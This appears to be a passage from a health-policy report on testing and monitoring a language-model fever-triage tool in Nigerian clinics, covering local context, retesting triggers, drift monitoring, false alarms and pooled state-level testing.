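**Supplying local context** is the natural remedy when the same findings call for different decisions in different places. Cai and colleagues recommend looking for extra information that makes the relationship between findings and the right decision the same in both places. A child with fever and headache may need different care in Kebbi and Oyo, but the right decision may be the same in both once the input includes whether there is a meningitis outbreak. Nobody has yet shown that this works for fever triage, and the Kano study showed that a model may not follow a local rule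 in its prompt, so the ministry should repeat the paired vignette tests after adding such information.

Adding missing illnesses to a benchmark reveals a model's errors but does not correct them. If a model sends every child with a cold to hospital in the new vignettes, the developer still has to change the prompt or the model, and then test the change on other vignettes.

**Withholding the tool** from general use can still leave room for limited uses. Gabriel and Olawuyi suggest that a model that under-triages could still be safe if a physician reviewed its REFER TODAY ratings for seriously ill patients. At a clinic with 50 fever patients a day, Llama 3.1 8B would give about five patients that rating, which a physician could manage if the clinic had one. But the review would miss the two patients a day who needed same-day referral but whom the model kept at the clinic. A clinic could also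 let the tool raise, but never lower, the urgency a health worker has chosen. This would prevent the tool's rating from causing a health worker to drop a referral, but it would lead to more unnecessary referrals.

### When to test again

A good result applies only to the version of the tool that was tested, in the seasons and conditions of the test. The ministry should decide in advance which changes require a new check.

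| Change | Why it matters | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| A new season | Different illnesses, and a positive RDT means something different | Recalculate the score; test on patients if the season is new to the tool |
| An outbreak | The same findings may need a more urgent decision | Run outbreak vignettes with the updated prompt that week |
| Falling malaria prevalence | Fewer fevers are malarial, and immunity later declines | Label a new sample of patients after each malaria survey |
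| A malaria or meningitis vaccination campaign | The ages and illnesses of patients change | Compare the registers before and after, then recalculate |
| A new model version or prompt | Error rates can change although the patients have not | Rerun all stored cases before switching |

Clinics can watch for gradual changes between tests of the tool. If the share of positive RDTs was between 20% and 60% during testing and later reaches 75%, the clinic is using the tool in conditions where no one has tested it.

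Labelling a small random sample of cases also helps. The monitor in *Available Guardrails* labels 5%. At a clinic with 50 fever patients a day, a 5% sample would include 250 patients in 100 days, enough to notice a rise in over-triage. Only about five of them would be emergencies, too few to estimate how often the tool misses emergencies. Staff should therefore also investigate every patient who reaches hospital as an emergency after the tool advised keeping them at the clinic.

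Frequent checks produce false alarms. The same monitor checks two signals 40 times each. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the 80 checks would produce about four false alarms even if nothing had changed. A Bonferroni correction limits false alarms by dividing the permitted 5% among all the checks, but real changes then take longer to detect.

### Whether small clinics can afford local testing

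Repeated local testing matters because good results elsewhere can give false reassurance. Riley and colleagues describe the Wells score, which doctors use to judge whether a patient has a clot in the leg. Among patients the score rated low risk, 3% of hospital outpatients had a clot, compared with 12% of family doctors' patients. A family doctor who relied on the hospital figure would have missed four times as many clots as expected. Error rates can also differ within one organisation. Korom and colleagues found notable variation between the Nairobi clinics, although the overall result favoured the AI.

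One objection is that a small clinic sees too few emergencies to run this test. A clinic with four fever patients a day, 2% of them emergencies, sees about 29 emergencies a year. It would need more than three years to reach the usual minimum of 100 and about ten to reach the 300 in the test plan, and the model would have been replaced long before then.

Delay may also harm patients. Gabriel and Olawuyi point out that without the tool, patients in such clinics often see a health worker with limited training and no decision support. This is a strong argument against delay if the tool helps patients, but the Nairobi trial did not show that it does, and no trial has tested such a tool in a clinic like those in rural Zamfara.

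The objection applies to individual clinics but not to states. Sixty clinics that each contribute a few emergencies can together provide enough for a test, and the state can share the cost with neighbouring states for cases with clear danger signs. Ulichney and Coston's correction needs no patient outcomes from the new site, so it could help decide where to test first. It cannot replace a test where the same findings may imply a different outcome.

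The clinic's share of the work can then be small. Each month, staff could count fever patients, positive RDTs and referrals, and report any patient who became an emergency after the tool advised keeping them at the clinic. If the counts move outside the range seen in the state's test, the ministry can investigate and, if necessary, suspend the tool there.
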